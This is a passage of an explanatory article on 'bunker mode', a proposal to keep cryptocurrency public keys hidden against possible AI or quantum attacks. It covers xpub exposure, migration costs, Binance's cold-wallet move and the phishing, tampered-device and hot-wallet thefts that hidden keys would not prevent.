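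Drake and his co-authors had proposed a defence against one kind of quantum computer, and Drake then applied it to an attack by AI. But nobody outside the laboratories knows how long an AI-discovered attack on secp256k1 would take, if one exists.

Drake's timetable implies a slow or restricted attack. According to Basis Desk, he gave custodians eight to twelve weeks to migrate and change addresses at each spend, although he wanted Binance to empty two exposed Bitcoin addresses "ASAP". A migration of two or three months would be too slow if thieves could already recover keys in minutes. It makes more sense if recovering each key takes a lot of time or money, or if the only people who have the method won't use it to steal.

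Even if the first version of an attack were slow, later versions might be faster. Babbush and colleagues repeat a saying among cryptographers that "attacks always get better", and on fast quantum hardware they expect attacks at rest and during a spend to become possible at about the same time. In that case, there would be no slow period when bunker mode could help. Owners might not notice the change either, since the researchers think the first sign of a working quantum computer could be thefts on a blockchain instead of an announcement. Thefts could also be the first sign of a mathematical attack if its discoverers kept it secret.

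The critics' argument about spending seems weaker than it first appears against the threat Drake defined, but nearly decisive against a faster one. Owners can reduce the danger by spending rarely and splitting their holdings across several addresses, but they cannot tell which kind of attack to expect.

### Getting the coins out again

Drake accepted part of the criticism from the beginning. He said that a safe exit would require "post-AI cryptography", meaning signatures that would withstand mathematical attacks by AI as well as quantum computers.

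If an attack is slow, the owner can simply wait for a better type of address and then move the coins there. The owner signs one last ECDSA transaction, the network confirms it within minutes or hours, and the coins reach the new address before anyone can use the exposed key.

With a fast attack, a thief could take the coins during the last ECDSA transaction, even if their destination is perfectly secure. To prevent this, the network would have to change the rules for the old addresses too, so that an ECDSA signature alone no longer released the money. The owner would also have to supply some other proof that a thief could not compute from the public key. An owner can't make this change alone, because every computer on the network has to apply the same rules.

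Ben-Sasson's demand for new wallets means different things for slow and fast attacks. Against a slow attack, wallets mostly lack a convenience feature. Ethereum wallets would need to empty an account automatically whenever its owner spends from it, using cryptography that already exists. Against a fast attack, wallets would need a new kind of signature, and the network would have to accept it.

Since 2023, Ethereum users have been able to set up smart wallets, accounts run by a program that can change the signing key without changing the address. This removes one of the main reasons for keeping an exposed key. But Babbush and colleagues point out that every instruction to a smart wallet still enters the network through an ordinary account with an ECDSA key, so they regard the protection as incomplete.

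Someone who enters bunker mode now and fears a fast attack may have to leave their savings untouched for a year and a half or more. EconoTimes gives mid-2028 as the target for Ethereum's upgrades against quantum and AI attacks. Basis Desk reports that Drake hopes to see usable tools for hash-based signatures in wallets and smart contracts within months, but protection for every ordinary account would arrive well after that. Many long-term investors leave their savings untouched anyway, but that isn't possible for a business that pays its staff in crypto or for anyone who might suddenly need the money.

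### Keys that other people already have

Herbert's objection applies even to coins that never move. It concerns the extended public key, or xpub, which most Bitcoin wallets create for each account.

The xpub consists of one public key, Q, and an extra number called a chain code. To find the public key of address number i, the software hashes Q, the chain code and i to get a number h, then computes Q + hG, where G is again the curve's fixed point. This requires no private key, so anyone with the xpub can compute the public key of every address in the account, including addresses the owner has not used yet.

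This lets software watch an account without being able to spend from it. A phone app can show the balance while the private keys stay on a hardware device. A shop can give each customer a new address, and a portfolio tracker or tax program can find every payment. Apart from the loss of privacy, an xpub was safe to share with such services as long as nobody could turn a public key into a private one.

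Bunker mode drops that assumption. Someone may have received coins at twenty fresh addresses and never spent any of them, so the blockchain shows only hashes of the twenty public keys. But if the owner once gave the account's extended public key (xpub) to a portfolio tracker, the company that runs the tracker can compute all twenty keys, and so can anyone who buys, steals or subpoenas its records. Moving the coins to a new address in the same account doesn't help, because the same xpub yields that address's public key too.

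Babbush and colleagues discuss the same problem under the name "offchain exposure" and add a more serious warning. In the usual kind of account, an attacker who has the xpub and breaks just one private key can derive the rest without breaking any more. This also weakens Drake's reassurance to smaller holders. An attacker with the xpub can treat twenty addresses holding 5 bitcoin each as a single target worth 100 bitcoin, even though each one looks less attractive than one of Satoshi's addresses, which hold 50.

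Nobody seems to have counted how many coins this affects. About 6.9 million bitcoin are behind exposed keys according to the March paper, and 6.26 million according to Schultze-Kraft's count. Both figures include only keys exposed on the Bitcoin blockchain, not those a company can compute from an xpub in its database. At most about 69% of all bitcoin is therefore behind hidden keys, and the true share is lower by an unknown amount.

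Public keys can also leak through other blockchains. When Bitcoin Cash split off from Bitcoin in 2017, everyone who held bitcoin received the same amount of the new currency at the same address, controlled by the same private key. Some people sold their Bitcoin Cash and left their bitcoin alone. Anyone can read their public keys on the Bitcoin Cash blockchain, even though the keys still look hidden on Bitcoin's. This problem is more common among Ethereum users, because the same address usually works on many related networks and a single transaction sent from it on any of them exposes its public key for all of them.

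Signed messages are even easier to overlook. In Torpey's summary, Drake advised large holders to use addresses that have never signed a transaction. This is slightly too loose, because people also use their keys to sign things that never reach a blockchain, such as a login to a website, an offer to trade a token, or a statement proving that they own an address. On Ethereum, anyone who receives such a signature can compute the public key from it, even if the blockchain shows no transactions from the account. Drake's own definition, "addresses whose pubkeys remain hidden behind a hash", covers this case, but an owner can't confirm that an address meets it by looking at the blockchain.

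Shared wallets spread public keys further by design. In a two-of-three wallet, any two of three people can approve a payment. To create the shared addresses, each person's software needs the other two people's public keys, often as xpubs. A company that coordinates the wallet may hold all three. The first payment exposes all three keys on the blockchain, including the key of the person who did not sign.

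A shared wallet has an advantage because a thief would need two private keys instead of one. But Babbush and colleagues note that this increases the attacker's work only in proportion to the number of signatures, and that an attacker with enough machines could work on the keys at the same time. Requiring several signatures therefore adds work to a slow attack but doesn't make up for keys that have already leaked.

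Hiding a key can still help after an app has seen it. A thief who has only the blockchain still can't get at the coins, and would have to find a leak for each owner or break into a service that holds data on many of them. Herbert's objection seems to matter most for individuals who manage their coins through apps made by others. It probably matters less for the exchanges that Drake addressed first, if they generate their keys on their own systems and don't share the xpubs.

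### What Ledger's software sent

In November, many people learned how little they knew about the data their wallets sent out. Kaloyan Kosev, a developer at the wallet company Ambire, reported on 10 November that a software kit from Ledger, the largest maker of hardware wallets, was sending information about users' transactions to Ledger's servers. Other companies use the kit to connect their apps to Ledger devices, and it sent the data unless an app had switched the feature off.

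Wise (2026), in *Ledger’s SDK snitched users’ transaction data and device info*, reports that the servers received the device's model and software version, the blockchain addresses that customers had paid or looked up, and transaction details. For Ethereum, the kit sent a report for every request to sign a transaction or a structured message. Ledger had added the feature to its live software in April, at first directing reports to a test server and, in a later version, to its regular servers.

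The list does not include xpubs, private keys or seed phrases. A server that receives an ordinary address gets no more information about the key than the blockchain already shows. Wise also looked at Ledger's own wallet app and found that its Bitcoin module queries a Ledger server for one address at a time. This is better for bunker mode than sending an xpub and letting the server compute the addresses. The app does send signed transactions, which contain public keys, through a Ledger server, but it does so to broadcast them to the whole network.

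The finding is therefore evidence of a privacy problem, but it does not show that Ledger held anyone's hidden keys. A server that receives queries about forty addresses from one device can guess that they belong to the same person, which could help a thief or kidnapper choose a victim. But it can't compute the public keys from the addresses.

Ledger's security team replied that the transmissions were part of "clear signing", a feature that turns raw transaction data into text users can read before they approve a transaction. The descriptions are too large to store on the device, so the software looks them up on a server. The team also said that Ledger keeps none of the data and that app makers can replace the default module with their own.

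Users have to take the statement about storage on trust. They were also relying on trust for months before Kosev's report, when most did not know that the software was sending anything. This gives some support to Herbert's broader worry. The data turned out not to reveal any hidden keys in this case, but few owners could have checked that themselves, and other wallet apps routinely collect xpubs as part of their service.

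### Starting again with a new account

Owners can fix this by creating a new account, never sharing its xpub, and moving the coins there. They don't need a new seed phrase, because most wallets separate accounts with "hardened" derivation, the stricter of two ways to derive keys. Someone who holds the old account's xpub will see the coins leave but can't use it to compute the new account's public keys.

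Drake advises using another address from the same seed phrase, but a new address in the old account is enough only if nobody else has the xpub. Otherwise the owner needs a new account. Most users have probably never had a reason to notice the difference between an address and an account.

Keeping the new xpub private is harder than creating it. Many hardware wallets send it to a companion app during setup, because the app needs it to find addresses and show a balance. If the app then sends the xpub to a server, the new account is no better hidden than the old one. A careful owner would use software that keeps the xpub on their own computer and would check balances against their own copy of the blockchain. Asking an outside server about individual addresses is a reasonable compromise, since it reveals which coins belong together but not the keys.

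The owner also has to give up some services. A portfolio tracker can still watch a list of addresses, but someone must update the list by hand after each move. An exchange could publish addresses to help prove its reserves, but signing a message with each one would expose the keys. The participants in a shared wallet all have to create a new account at the same time. They still need one another's public keys, so those keys are only as well hidden as they are on the least careful participant's computer.

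An owner who finds a key on a blockchain knows it is exposed, but one who doesn't find it there can't be sure it is still hidden, because a copy of the xpub may remain in an old backup, a former employee's files or the records of a defunct company. For coins that have sat in the same account for years, moving them to a new account is safer than trying to remember every app that ever connected to the old one.

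## What would the move cost users and exchanges?

Moving coins to a new address usually costs less than a dollar in fees. Mistakes can cost far more, and exchanges would have to change routines that depend on their addresses staying the same. In December Binance, the largest crypto exchange, moved about $15 billion in bitcoin to new addresses within days. This weakens the criticism that bunker mode is impractical for big reserves, but it is only weak evidence about wallets in daily use.

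### Who could move the exposed coins

Of the 6.26 million exposed bitcoin in Schultze-Kraft's October count, nearly 1.8 million were on exchanges, making up 57% of all exchange balances. For bitcoin held elsewhere, the exposed share works out at roughly 26%.

| Exposed coins | Million bitcoin | Who could move them |
|---|---|---|
| Very old coins whose format shows the key | 1.71 | Early owners who still have their private keys |
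| Other coins whose format shows the key | About 0.2 | Their owners, by choosing a hashed format |
| Coins on exchanges | Nearly 1.8 | The exchanges |
| Other coins at reused addresses | About 2.5 | Their owners, if they still have their private keys |

(The last two rows assume that nearly all the exposed coins on exchanges are at reused addresses.)

The exchanges' coins should be the easiest to secure, because relatively few companies control them and they all have staff who look after keys. Nobody can move coins if the private key is lost or the owner died without telling anyone where it was. About a million of the very old coins are attributed to Satoshi, who has not been heard from since 2011. If those never move, more than half of the coins in the first row will stay exposed whatever other holders do.

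However, age alone is poor evidence that a key is lost. Basis Desk's *Exposed Bitcoin Supply Drops 3.7% on Quantum Migrations* (2026) reports that in early December someone moved 15,400 bitcoin that had sat untouched for nearly 17 years. The coins came from 308 rewards for mining blocks in December 2009 and January 2010.

### What a move costs in fees

A Bitcoin fee depends on how much room a transaction takes up in a block, not on the coins' value. Moving one coin from an older hashed address takes roughly 190 bytes, which would have cost about 10 cents at the rates Basis Desk displayed on 7 December. On Ethereum, the five transactions in the earlier example of emptying an account would have cost about 9 cents altogether. Both networks were busier on 3 December, when the same moves would have cost about 65 cents on Bitcoin and 90 cents on Ethereum.

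Fees would rise if everyone moved at once. A Bitcoin block has room for about 5,000 of these simple moves, and miners add about 144 blocks a day. If ten million people each moved one coin, they would fill every block for about two weeks, and anyone making an ordinary payment would have to outbid them. In April 2024, when a craze for new tokens filled the blocks, the average fee briefly passed $100. Avoiding such a rise in fees is another reason for the slow migration Drake calls for.

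An owner whose savings arrived as several hundred small payments has to pay for the transaction space each coin takes up. Combining the coins in one transaction is cheapest, but it lets anyone watching infer that they probably belong to one person, which Satoshi's original advice was meant to prevent. Sending each coin to its own new address keeps them separate, but the fee is slightly higher and the owner has more addresses to look after.

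### Why mistakes matter more

Buterin said he had lost more to botched migrations than to hacks. This is one person's experience, and he has probably tried far more experimental software than most people, but he also knows far more about wallets than most of those who would have to migrate.

Binance's co-founder Changpeng Zhao had raised a similar concern in March. According to Bartek (2026), in *CZ Says Crypto Must Upgrade to Post-Quantum Algorithms*, the risks Zhao listed in switching to post-quantum cryptography included network splits, bugs in new code, and the manual transfers that people who hold their own keys would have to make. Bunker mode avoids the first two because it uses the cryptography that networks already have, but it still requires manual transfers, and on Ethereum it requires many more of them.

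Some mistakes are simple, such as pasting the wrong address or sending a token over a network that the receiving wallet does not support. Others surface only years later. Many wallets let the owner add a passphrase to the seed phrase, and a mistyped passphrase opens a different, valid wallet without an error message. Someone who sends coins there and later types the passphrase correctly will find an empty wallet.

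Backups can also go out of date. Early versions of Bitcoin's main software generated each private key independently, and a backup covered only about the next hundred keys. Anyone who still uses such a wallet and takes a new address after every payment will eventually hold coins whose key is missing from the old backup. Seed phrases solved this problem for individuals, which is why Drake could say his plan required no new backup. But people who share a wallet and start a new account need a new copy of its configuration file, which lists everyone's public keys. If they lose both that file and one of the seed phrases, the remaining phrases may not be enough to recover the money.

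People usually test a new wallet by sending it a small amount and then sending that amount back. The return payment defeats the purpose of bunker mode because it exposes the new key. A better test is to restore the wallet from its backup on a second device before sending any money, and check that it shows the same address. This also tests the backup, but it takes another device and patience that many people lack.

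Even a small chance of error adds up when the owner has to move the money repeatedly. Nobody seems to have measured how often people lose coins this way, but if each manual move carried a 1 in 200 chance of losing everything, someone who moved their savings once would run a risk of 0.5%, while someone who paid a bill from the same account every month and moved the remainder by hand each time would run a risk of nearly 6% a year. The monthly routine would be worth it only if they thought theft through a broken curve was at least that likely.

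Bitcoin users mostly avoid the repeated risk because their wallets handle the change automatically. For most Ethereum users, the risk is a strong reason to keep savings and spending in separate accounts, so that they have to move the savings only once.

### Ether that is locked up

Some owners can't move their ether right away because they have staked it, which means they have locked it up as a deposit and are paid to help run the Ethereum network. Each deposit has a withdrawal address that the owner can't change once it is set. If the key to that address is exposed, the owner generally has to end the deposit, wait for the ether to arrive at the exposed address, move it to a new address, and start a new deposit from there.

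Ethereum limits how much ether can leave staking each day to prevent a sudden drop in the network's security. In September 2025 the wait to leave was more than 40 days. There can also be a queue to get back in, and the ether earns nothing while it waits. A rush to replace exposed withdrawal addresses would lengthen both queues. Moving is often easier for people who stake through a pool, because they hold a transferable token that represents their share.

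A staker's computer also signs messages every few minutes with a separate key on another curve, BLS12-381. According to Basis Desk, Drake considers that curve more exposed than secp256k1. Bunker mode can't hide this key because it has to keep signing. A thief with the key could get the deposit fined but could not redirect the withdrawal.

### Why exchanges keep the same addresses

Exchanges have so many exposed coins partly because customers, business partners and auditors all find permanent addresses convenient.

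An exchange gives each customer a deposit address, which many customers save and use for years. The exchange periodically sweeps the deposits into a central wallet. The first sweep exposes the address's key, so any later deposit there is vulnerable until the next sweep. The exchange could issue a new address after every sweep, but customers would keep sending money to the old ones, so it would have to monitor a growing number of old addresses indefinitely and sweep them more often. The sums at each address are usually small, though, so this is probably the least urgent part of the problem if the attack is slow.

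Approved-address lists cause more friction. Investment funds and trading firms often let their wallets send money only to addresses that several employees have checked, and many exchanges make customers wait before they can use a newly approved address. The lists protect against thieves who break into an account and try to send the money to themselves. If an exchange changes an address after every spend, each firm that sends money there has to approve the new one. Employees who approve new addresses every week may check them less carefully, which would weaken a defence against a much more common kind of theft.

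Exchanges also have to update their proofs of reserves, the reports that let customers compare the coins an exchange holds with what it owes them. These reports usually list the exchange's addresses, and after a move the listed addresses may look empty. 채 (2026), in *바이낸스, 콜드월렛 자산 새 주소로 나눠 옮긴다…양자 저항 아닌 임시 보호책*, passes on a warning from the news site Cointribune that Binance would need to explain how its transfers matched its reserves. Binance promised an updated proof once it had finished, but gave no date.

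In the meantime, anyone can see the coins leave addresses known to belong to the exchange, but that doesn't prove who controls the new addresses. Signed messages would expose the new public keys, so the exchange might instead show those keys privately to an auditor. The auditor would then have to guard them, and customers would have to take the auditor's word.

Withdrawals are the hardest part, because an exchange has to refill its hot wallet from cold storage as customers take money out. Suppose it has 42,500 bitcoin at one cold address and the hot wallet needs 500. In bunker mode the staff have to move all 42,500, sending 500 to the hot wallet and 42,000 to a new cold address. At early December's prices, they would be moving nearly $1.9 billion to release about $22 million. If the exchange had divided the coins among 85 addresses of 500 each, it could empty one address per top-up and leave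 the others alone. Preparing 85 addresses takes more work at the start, but each later top-up is simpler and exposes far fewer coins.

None of this helps the hot wallet itself. An exchange can only keep the balance there low, which means opening cold storage more often to refill it.

Large exchanges also have to do this on many blockchains. By mid-November, Binance had reopened withdrawals on 87 networks after a security incident and was still warning customers of delays (Thompson, 2026, *Binance Reopens Withdrawals on 87 Networks, Targets Full Recovery*). The incident was unrelated to bunker mode, but it gives an idea of how many separate systems an exchange may have to change.

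### Drake's narrower advice in December

Drake's 3 December timetable applied to Binance and other custodians. According to Basis Desk, he said individuals with less than $10 million did not need to do anything.

In October, Drake called for a mass migration that would start with the largest holders, and critics could reasonably ask what would happen when millions of inexperienced people joined in. His December advice avoided that problem by leaving those people out, so it cost almost everyone nothing. But the advice is only as reliable as Satoshi's shield.

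The cut-off is unclear, because his alternative threshold, 50 bitcoin, was worth only about $2.8 million that day. Someone with 100 bitcoin was above that threshold but well below the other.

### Binance moves $15 billion

Binance announced on 5 December that it was moving its cold storage to addresses with no public-key history. It told customers they did not need to do anything and called the change "standard address management practice across the industry", in a notice quoted by The Rupture Brief's *Binance Moves About $15 Billion in Bitcoin Into Addresses* (2026). The phrase describes the method fairly but fits Binance's own record less well, since Drake had just singled out two of its addresses for having exposed keys.

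Binance gave no timetable, but by the next day Galaxy Research had counted about 340,525 bitcoin in eight new addresses. So the move took Binance days, whereas Drake had allowed other custodians two or three months. Binance described it as a precaution against quantum computers, and there is no public evidence that Drake's post prompted it.

This is good evidence against the view that big custodians can't practically hide their keys. The transfers damaged public confidence, or at least risked doing so. Bitcoin had fallen from above $61,000 at the start of the month to about $48,000, and billions of dollars leaving an exchange's known wallets could easily have looked like preparation for a sale. 채 notes that such transfers did not mean Binance was selling its reserves or sending customers' money to another platform. Binance also had to warn customers about impostors offering fake upgrades.

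The headline figure is an uncertain measure of how much the move reduced exposure. Galaxy's count of exposed bitcoin, which is higher than Glassnode's, fell by about 270,000 coins (3.7%) over the week, to just under 7 million. But Binance and the early miner had together moved about 356,000. Either some of Binance's coins were already behind hidden keys, or other people exposed more coins in the same week. EconoTimes' *Galaxy Research Says Binance Moved 340,525.76 Bitcoin (BTC) to SegWit Addresses* (2026) mentions one wallet with an exposed key among the assets that Binance transferred, which is consistent with both explanations.

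The choice of eight addresses is also questionable. They hold an average of about 42,600 bitcoin each, more than 850 times as much as one of Satoshi's addresses. The news site Cryptonews, which 채 cites, noted that fewer and larger holdings are easier to manage and to prove, but that each key Binance later exposes will control more money. Once Binance spends from one of the eight, that address becomes a far better target than anything behind Satoshi's shield, unless the same transaction empties it.

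Binance may intend to change address after every spend, but it has not publicly committed to doing so. Cointribune counted six measures in the plan, including the move itself, a review of internal cryptography and money for shared migration tools, but not the repeated address changes. So far Binance has carried out the first half of bunker mode, but the second half involves most of the continuing work.

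Binance described the protection offered by the new addresses as temporary and said that full resistance to quantum computers depended on new signatures in the Bitcoin protocol. It also promised at least $10 million for open-source developers, researchers and trials of new protections. EconoTimes' *Binance Moves Cold-Wallet Holdings in Post-Quantum Security Upgrade* (2026) adds that outside experts will assess the applications and that a third party will audit the programme every year.

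### Who else moved

The early miner's transfer involved far less money but may have taken more nerve, since a mistake could have destroyed coins worth $714 million. Early reports put the transfer at about 2,900 bitcoin from 58 addresses, but Galaxy later put the total at 15,400. Galaxy thinks the same person still has another 5,500 bitcoin at old addresses. The miner has not publicly explained the move. The new addresses hide their keys, which suggests the move was a precaution, but someone preparing to sell would probably have used a modern address too.

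Twenty One Capital, a listed company whose main business is holding bitcoin, had much less to do because most of its reserve was already behind hidden keys. It moved its last 88 or so exposed coins. A company that mostly buys and holds can keep up bunker mode with almost no effort.

Before its emergency effort, known as "Code Red", Coinbase had a broader plan. OneKey (2026), a maker of hardware wallets, describes a July programme that aimed to add post-quantum cryptography to Coinbase's key-management system within a year. The upgrade can protect keys while Coinbase stores them and passes them between its machines, but it can't change which signatures Bitcoin accepts. Coinbase's coins therefore still depend on ECDSA, and on hidden keys if the company wants a stopgap.

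The coins that moved in these cases were all reserves or savings. None of the cases involved an exchange hiding the key of a busy hot wallet or a large group of ordinary Ethereum users changing accounts after each payment. The critics' objection that bunker mode is impractical therefore still stands for active wallets, though it was too broad for the whole plan. Limiting bunker mode to large, inactive holdings would still cover much of the money, including the coins a thief with an expensive attack would want most.

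Binance's customers got whatever protection the new addresses offer without having to do anything. But as The Rupture Brief points out, they have claims on the exchange's coins instead of their own keys, so they depend on its address policy. People who hold their own keys can set their own policy, but they have to move their coins themselves and bear the consequences of any mistakes.

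## Which thefts would hidden keys not stop?

Hiding a public key protects coins from a thief who could work out the private key from it, but not from one who already has the private key or who gets the owner to sign a payment. Critics of bunker mode argued in October that thieves take most stolen crypto in these other ways, without breaking the mathematics behind the signatures. The best-known thefts of the following weeks happened in these ways.

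Bunker mode blocks an attacker who tries to work backwards from the address. The hash doesn't stop someone who has the seed phrase, because they can calculate forwards from it, as the wallet does, to every address in the wallet, used or unused.

The argument is older than Drake's proposal. *This is the way most crypto is stolen*, which the hardware-wallet maker Trezor published in March 2026, describes emails that imitate a wallet company and use "manufactured urgency" to panic people into giving up control of their wallets. The title's claim may well be true if one counts victims. In dollars, a single theft from an exchange in October probably exceeds the losses from a great many phishing emails, though that theft also began when someone deceived an employee.

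### Phishing with leaked customer lists

Phishing means posing as someone the victim trusts in order to get a secret or a payment. It is easier when the attacker knows what the victim owns.

On 20 October, Keystone, another hardware wallet maker, found that someone had broken into its website. The intruder obtained 25,964 records of purchases made between 2024 and 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Keystone to Destroy 18,835 Hardware Wallets After Hackers Steal Device Verification Key* (2026). The records contained names, contact details, shipping addresses and orders. Keystone had promised to delete shipping data 180 days after each order, but its deletion tool had been failing and the company didn't notice in time.

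No seed phrases or private keys leaked, and Keystone has reported no thefts. But Onchain Diary's *Keystone Data Breach* points out that a criminal can learn from a customer list who keeps their own crypto, where they live and how much they were willing to spend on security. Someone seems to have used the data quickly. *Keystone to destroy almost 19,000 wallets after device key leak* (Harrison, 2026) reports that a customer described a fraudulent call from someone who had Keystone order information about 18 hours before the company confirmed the leak.

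The intruder also took the secret that Keystone devices use to prove they are genuine. The secret isn't used to sign transactions, but a counterfeit device with a copy could pass the company's online check. Keystone can't replace the secret in devices it has already made, so it will destroy 18,835 unsold ones. The company says owners can trust a device that arrived before 20 October and passes the check.

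Hidden keys would not help a Keystone customer who believed the caller. Hiding a public key keeps it from people reading the blockchain, but the caller wants the seed phrase, which the customer can hand over without making a transaction.

An attack in September gives some idea of how many people respond to such messages. Intruders got into Brevo, an email marketing service, and used it to write to the customers of several crypto companies from the companies' own addresses. Trezor's *Security incident at Brevo, our third-party email provider* reports that the intruders sent about 347,000 of the company's subscribers a "Critical Security Alert" about a supposed flaw in a chip. The link led to an app that asked for their wallet backup, another name for the seed phrase. Trezor disabled the link within 20 minutes, but 2,500 people, about seven in every thousand recipients, had already clicked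 on it. Clicking alone did no harm, and Trezor did not say how many people went on to enter their backup.

Fraudsters also use the post. *Snail Mail Phishing Targets Trezor and Ledger Wallet Users for Crypto Theft* (VPNCentral) describes letters that sent owners to fake setup pages. The Trezor version set a deadline of 15 February 2026 for an "authentication check" but exempted people who had recently bought certain models, as a genuine product notice might. Later in the year, thieves took the details of about 81,000 Trezor customers from a shipping company. Customers then reported receiving malicious QR codes by post, according to *Multiple crypto companies warn customers of phishing emails after alleged provider breach* (Greig, 2026).

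Some criminals use violence instead of deception, and a fresh address does not protect an owner who is forced to sign. In "wrench attacks", criminals threaten or injure owners until they hand over their coins. The security company CertiK, cited by Greig, counted $124 million in losses from these attacks in 2026 by early September. US prosecutors found that one theft ring had ranked its targets using customer lists stolen from crypto companies.

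Zach Herbert, one of Drake's critics, runs Foundation, a hardware-wallet company whose customers became phishing targets. In late October, Foundation confirmed that phishing emails had gone out from its official domain. EconoTimes' *Foundation Identifies More Than 23,000 Phishing Attempts* (2026) reports that some messages never arrived and that the company was still working out how many customers the breach might affect. Foundation also found customer details in old store records, although it had said that it deleted such data automatically after 60 days.

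### Tampered devices and weak seed phrases

A hardware wallet is supposed to keep the seed phrase inside the device, so that malware on the owner's computer can't copy it. In October Ledger confirmed that modified devices had reached buyers through resellers in Southeast Asia. Implants in the devices sent out their owners' seed phrases. The case centred on a reseller called CryptoBilis, and reported losses came to about $86 million.

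Trezor wallets were affected as well as Ledger's. On 2 November, Markovic (2026), in *Trezor warns some of its wallets may hide a seed-stealing implant*, reported a similar warning from Trezor. Two weeks later, Claessens (2026), in *Des circuits espions découverts dans des portefeuilles crypto Trezor*, put the number of altered Trezor Safe 5 devices at only three. They involved the same reseller, and Trezor had already begun to reorganise its distribution.

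If an owner had followed Drake's advice on one of these devices, the new address would have hidden its key from other people but not from the thief. Moving the change to another new address after each payment would not have helped, because the same stolen phrase generates that address too.

In the Coldcard case, a bug weakened the keys generated by Coldcard, a hardware wallet made by Coinkite. The bug was in the wallet's firmware, the software built into the device, and no tampering was involved. A wallet should choose its seed phrase at random from a range too large for anyone to search. If a bug makes the choice predictable enough, a thief can find the phrase without seeing a public key.

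Centers (2026) reports in *A shocking storage exploit bankrupts Bitcoiners* that by 1 August, Galaxy Research had identified three waves of suspected theft, totalling 1,367.05 bitcoin (about $88.6 million) from 4,585 addresses. The thefts were still going on then. The number of victims is unknown because one person can own many addresses. Galaxy recognised the thefts by one attacker's habits and warned that another thief could change a few details and escape the count.

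Harrison links to a later report that put Coldcard losses above $130 million. That would be about 2,000 bitcoin at the August price, although a higher bitcoin price may explain part of the increase. Together, the Ledger and Coldcard cases cost owners more than $200 million.

The stolen Coldcard funds averaged about 0.3 bitcoin per address, or roughly $19,000. Satoshi's shield did not protect these owners, because the thieves could take only coins secured by the faulty wallets, and they took small amounts as well as large ones.

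The case also shows a danger in keeping the same seed phrase, the most convenient part of Drake's plan. If the faulty firmware generated the phrase, a new address from that phrase is as unsafe as the old one, and updating the firmware does not repair the phrase. The owner has to generate a new seed phrase with a sound wallet and move the coins to it.

### When the owner's wallet signs for the thief

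Thieves can sometimes steal crypto without the private key. Electrum is a Bitcoin wallet that gets blockchain information from outside servers. Onchain Diary's *Electrum 4.8.3* describes a case in which a malicious server replaced a pending payment with one to the attacker, and the owner signed the replacement while trying to raise the fee. Two users, one of whom lost money, had reported the problem before Electrum released a corrected version on 24 October.

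The case is relevant to bunker mode because an owner who hurries to raise the fee and shorten the key's exposure may pay less attention to where the money is going. Hidden keys can't prevent the theft, because the owner signs the transaction and the network receives a valid signature.

Binance lost far more on 29 October, when thieves took $6.34 billion from its hot wallets in about four hours. The exchange's own report, published five days later and summarised in Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack*, traces the theft to a months-long campaign against its staff. In September someone posing as a recruiter interviewed a Binance engineer and gave him a coding assignment that contained malware. The attackers then took control of two other engineers' computers and eventually got Binance's internal signing service to approve the transfers.

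The attackers didn't need to steal a private key, because Binance's own signing service signed the payments and each blockchain treated them as authorised. Moving the coins to fresh addresses would not have helped, since the service would have signed payments from those too. Binance could have limited the damage by keeping less money in hot wallets or by setting stricter limits on what the signing service would approve.

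On Ethereum, the thieves gave their own contract partial control over a hot wallet by abusing EIP-7702, a feature that can also help ordinary users empty an account in one transaction. The wallet required several parties to sign together, so no single key could revoke the contract's control, and Binance had to improvise a procedure. The feature can still be suitable for bunker mode, but because it can move everything at once, it is dangerous if the owner approves the wrong instruction.

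About $2.85 billion of the stolen money was frozen or intercepted, according to the report, but Binance has not necessarily recovered it. By 4 November the exchange said it had replaced 98% of the affected assets, so it had covered most of the shortfall from its own resources. When it moved its cold storage in December, it was addressing a different danger, because the October thieves had taken money from hot wallets.

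### What part AI played

The day after the Binance theft, before the company had explained what happened, cybersecurity commentator Eric Schiffer warned of a coming "bloodbath of AI hacking" (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*). Binance's report gives the warning only limited support.

AI appears in two places in the report. In June an engineer looking for a popular AI coding tool downloaded a tampered installer for other software. Binance detected this and replaced his computer. In October the attackers used an internal AI tool in moving from the recruited engineer's machine to those of two colleagues, but Binance has not explained how they used it. AI had a documented and possibly important role in the October attack, but this does not mean that it planned the theft or broke any cryptography, and the fake recruiter could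 have succeeded without it.

The evidence in the Coldcard case is even weaker. Coinkite said it had to assume that somebody used AI, which is a sensible precaution for a company under attack but doesn't establish what the thieves did.

The evidence for ordinary fraud is firmer. Rapid7's *The Anatomy of a Crypto Fraud Pipeline* describes files the security company found on a server that supported phishing and fraudulent phone calls. The files included lists of phone numbers, scripts for dialling them, and signs that the operator had relied on AI coding assistants throughout. Although the victim still faces a familiar trick, AI seems to have helped with the programming, which could let one person build what used to take a team.

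The phrase "AI attacks" covers two different dangers. One is the mathematical shortcut Drake had in mind, which may or may not exist for wallet signatures. The other is the fraud and intrusion that criminals already carry out with AI's help. Bunker mode defends only against the first, and people who hear that it protects crypto from AI could easily miss the distinction.

### How migration helps fraudsters

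Critics could reasonably go further and argue that asking people to migrate could itself cause thefts. A message telling someone to move their savings immediately would normally look suspicious, but it looks less so if the news has been full of experts recommending the same thing.

Fraudsters already copy real emergencies that their targets are likely to have read about. The fake Trezor alert in September claimed that a chip had an "entropy" problem, meaning a lack of randomness. The Coldcard thefts had made that danger familiar less than six weeks earlier. The emails to Foundation's customers raised fears about a display module, and Harrison thinks the tampered Ledger devices inspired them.

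The Ethereum Foundation faced this difficulty on 6 December, when it had to tell Tornado Cash users to withdraw their money and holders of ordinary wallets to do nothing. Stone quotes its advice to "expect fake sites and fake recovery services". He thinks fake migration offers are a bigger risk to ordinary holders than the reported weakness in elliptic curves.

That seems right for December, at least for people with modest savings in ordinary wallets. They had no specific reason to move, and anyone who contacted them offering to help was probably a fraud. Drake's $10 million threshold also makes fraudulent messages easy for most people to recognise, because anyone who tells them to move at once is contradicting his advice.

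His October proposal was riskier in this respect because it called for a mass migration, so a small holder could reasonably have expected to receive instructions eventually. Drake's warning against rushing reduces the danger, but a fraudster can repeat the proposal without it.

Genuine bunker mode never requires an owner to type a seed phrase into a website or tell it to anyone, because the wallet already has what it needs to create another address. Anyone who asks for the phrase is therefore a thief. A fraudster can instead offer a "safe" address that the fraudster controls, so the owner also has to check that the new address comes from their own wallet.

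Keeping the same seed phrase also helps here, because owners who don't buy a new device avoid the resellers and customer databases that caused so much trouble in the autumn. Owners who suspect that their phrase is compromised do have to start again and choose where to buy a replacement while fraudsters are offering help. They could be deceived, as well as make honest mistakes when they move their money.

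### A limit, but not a refutation

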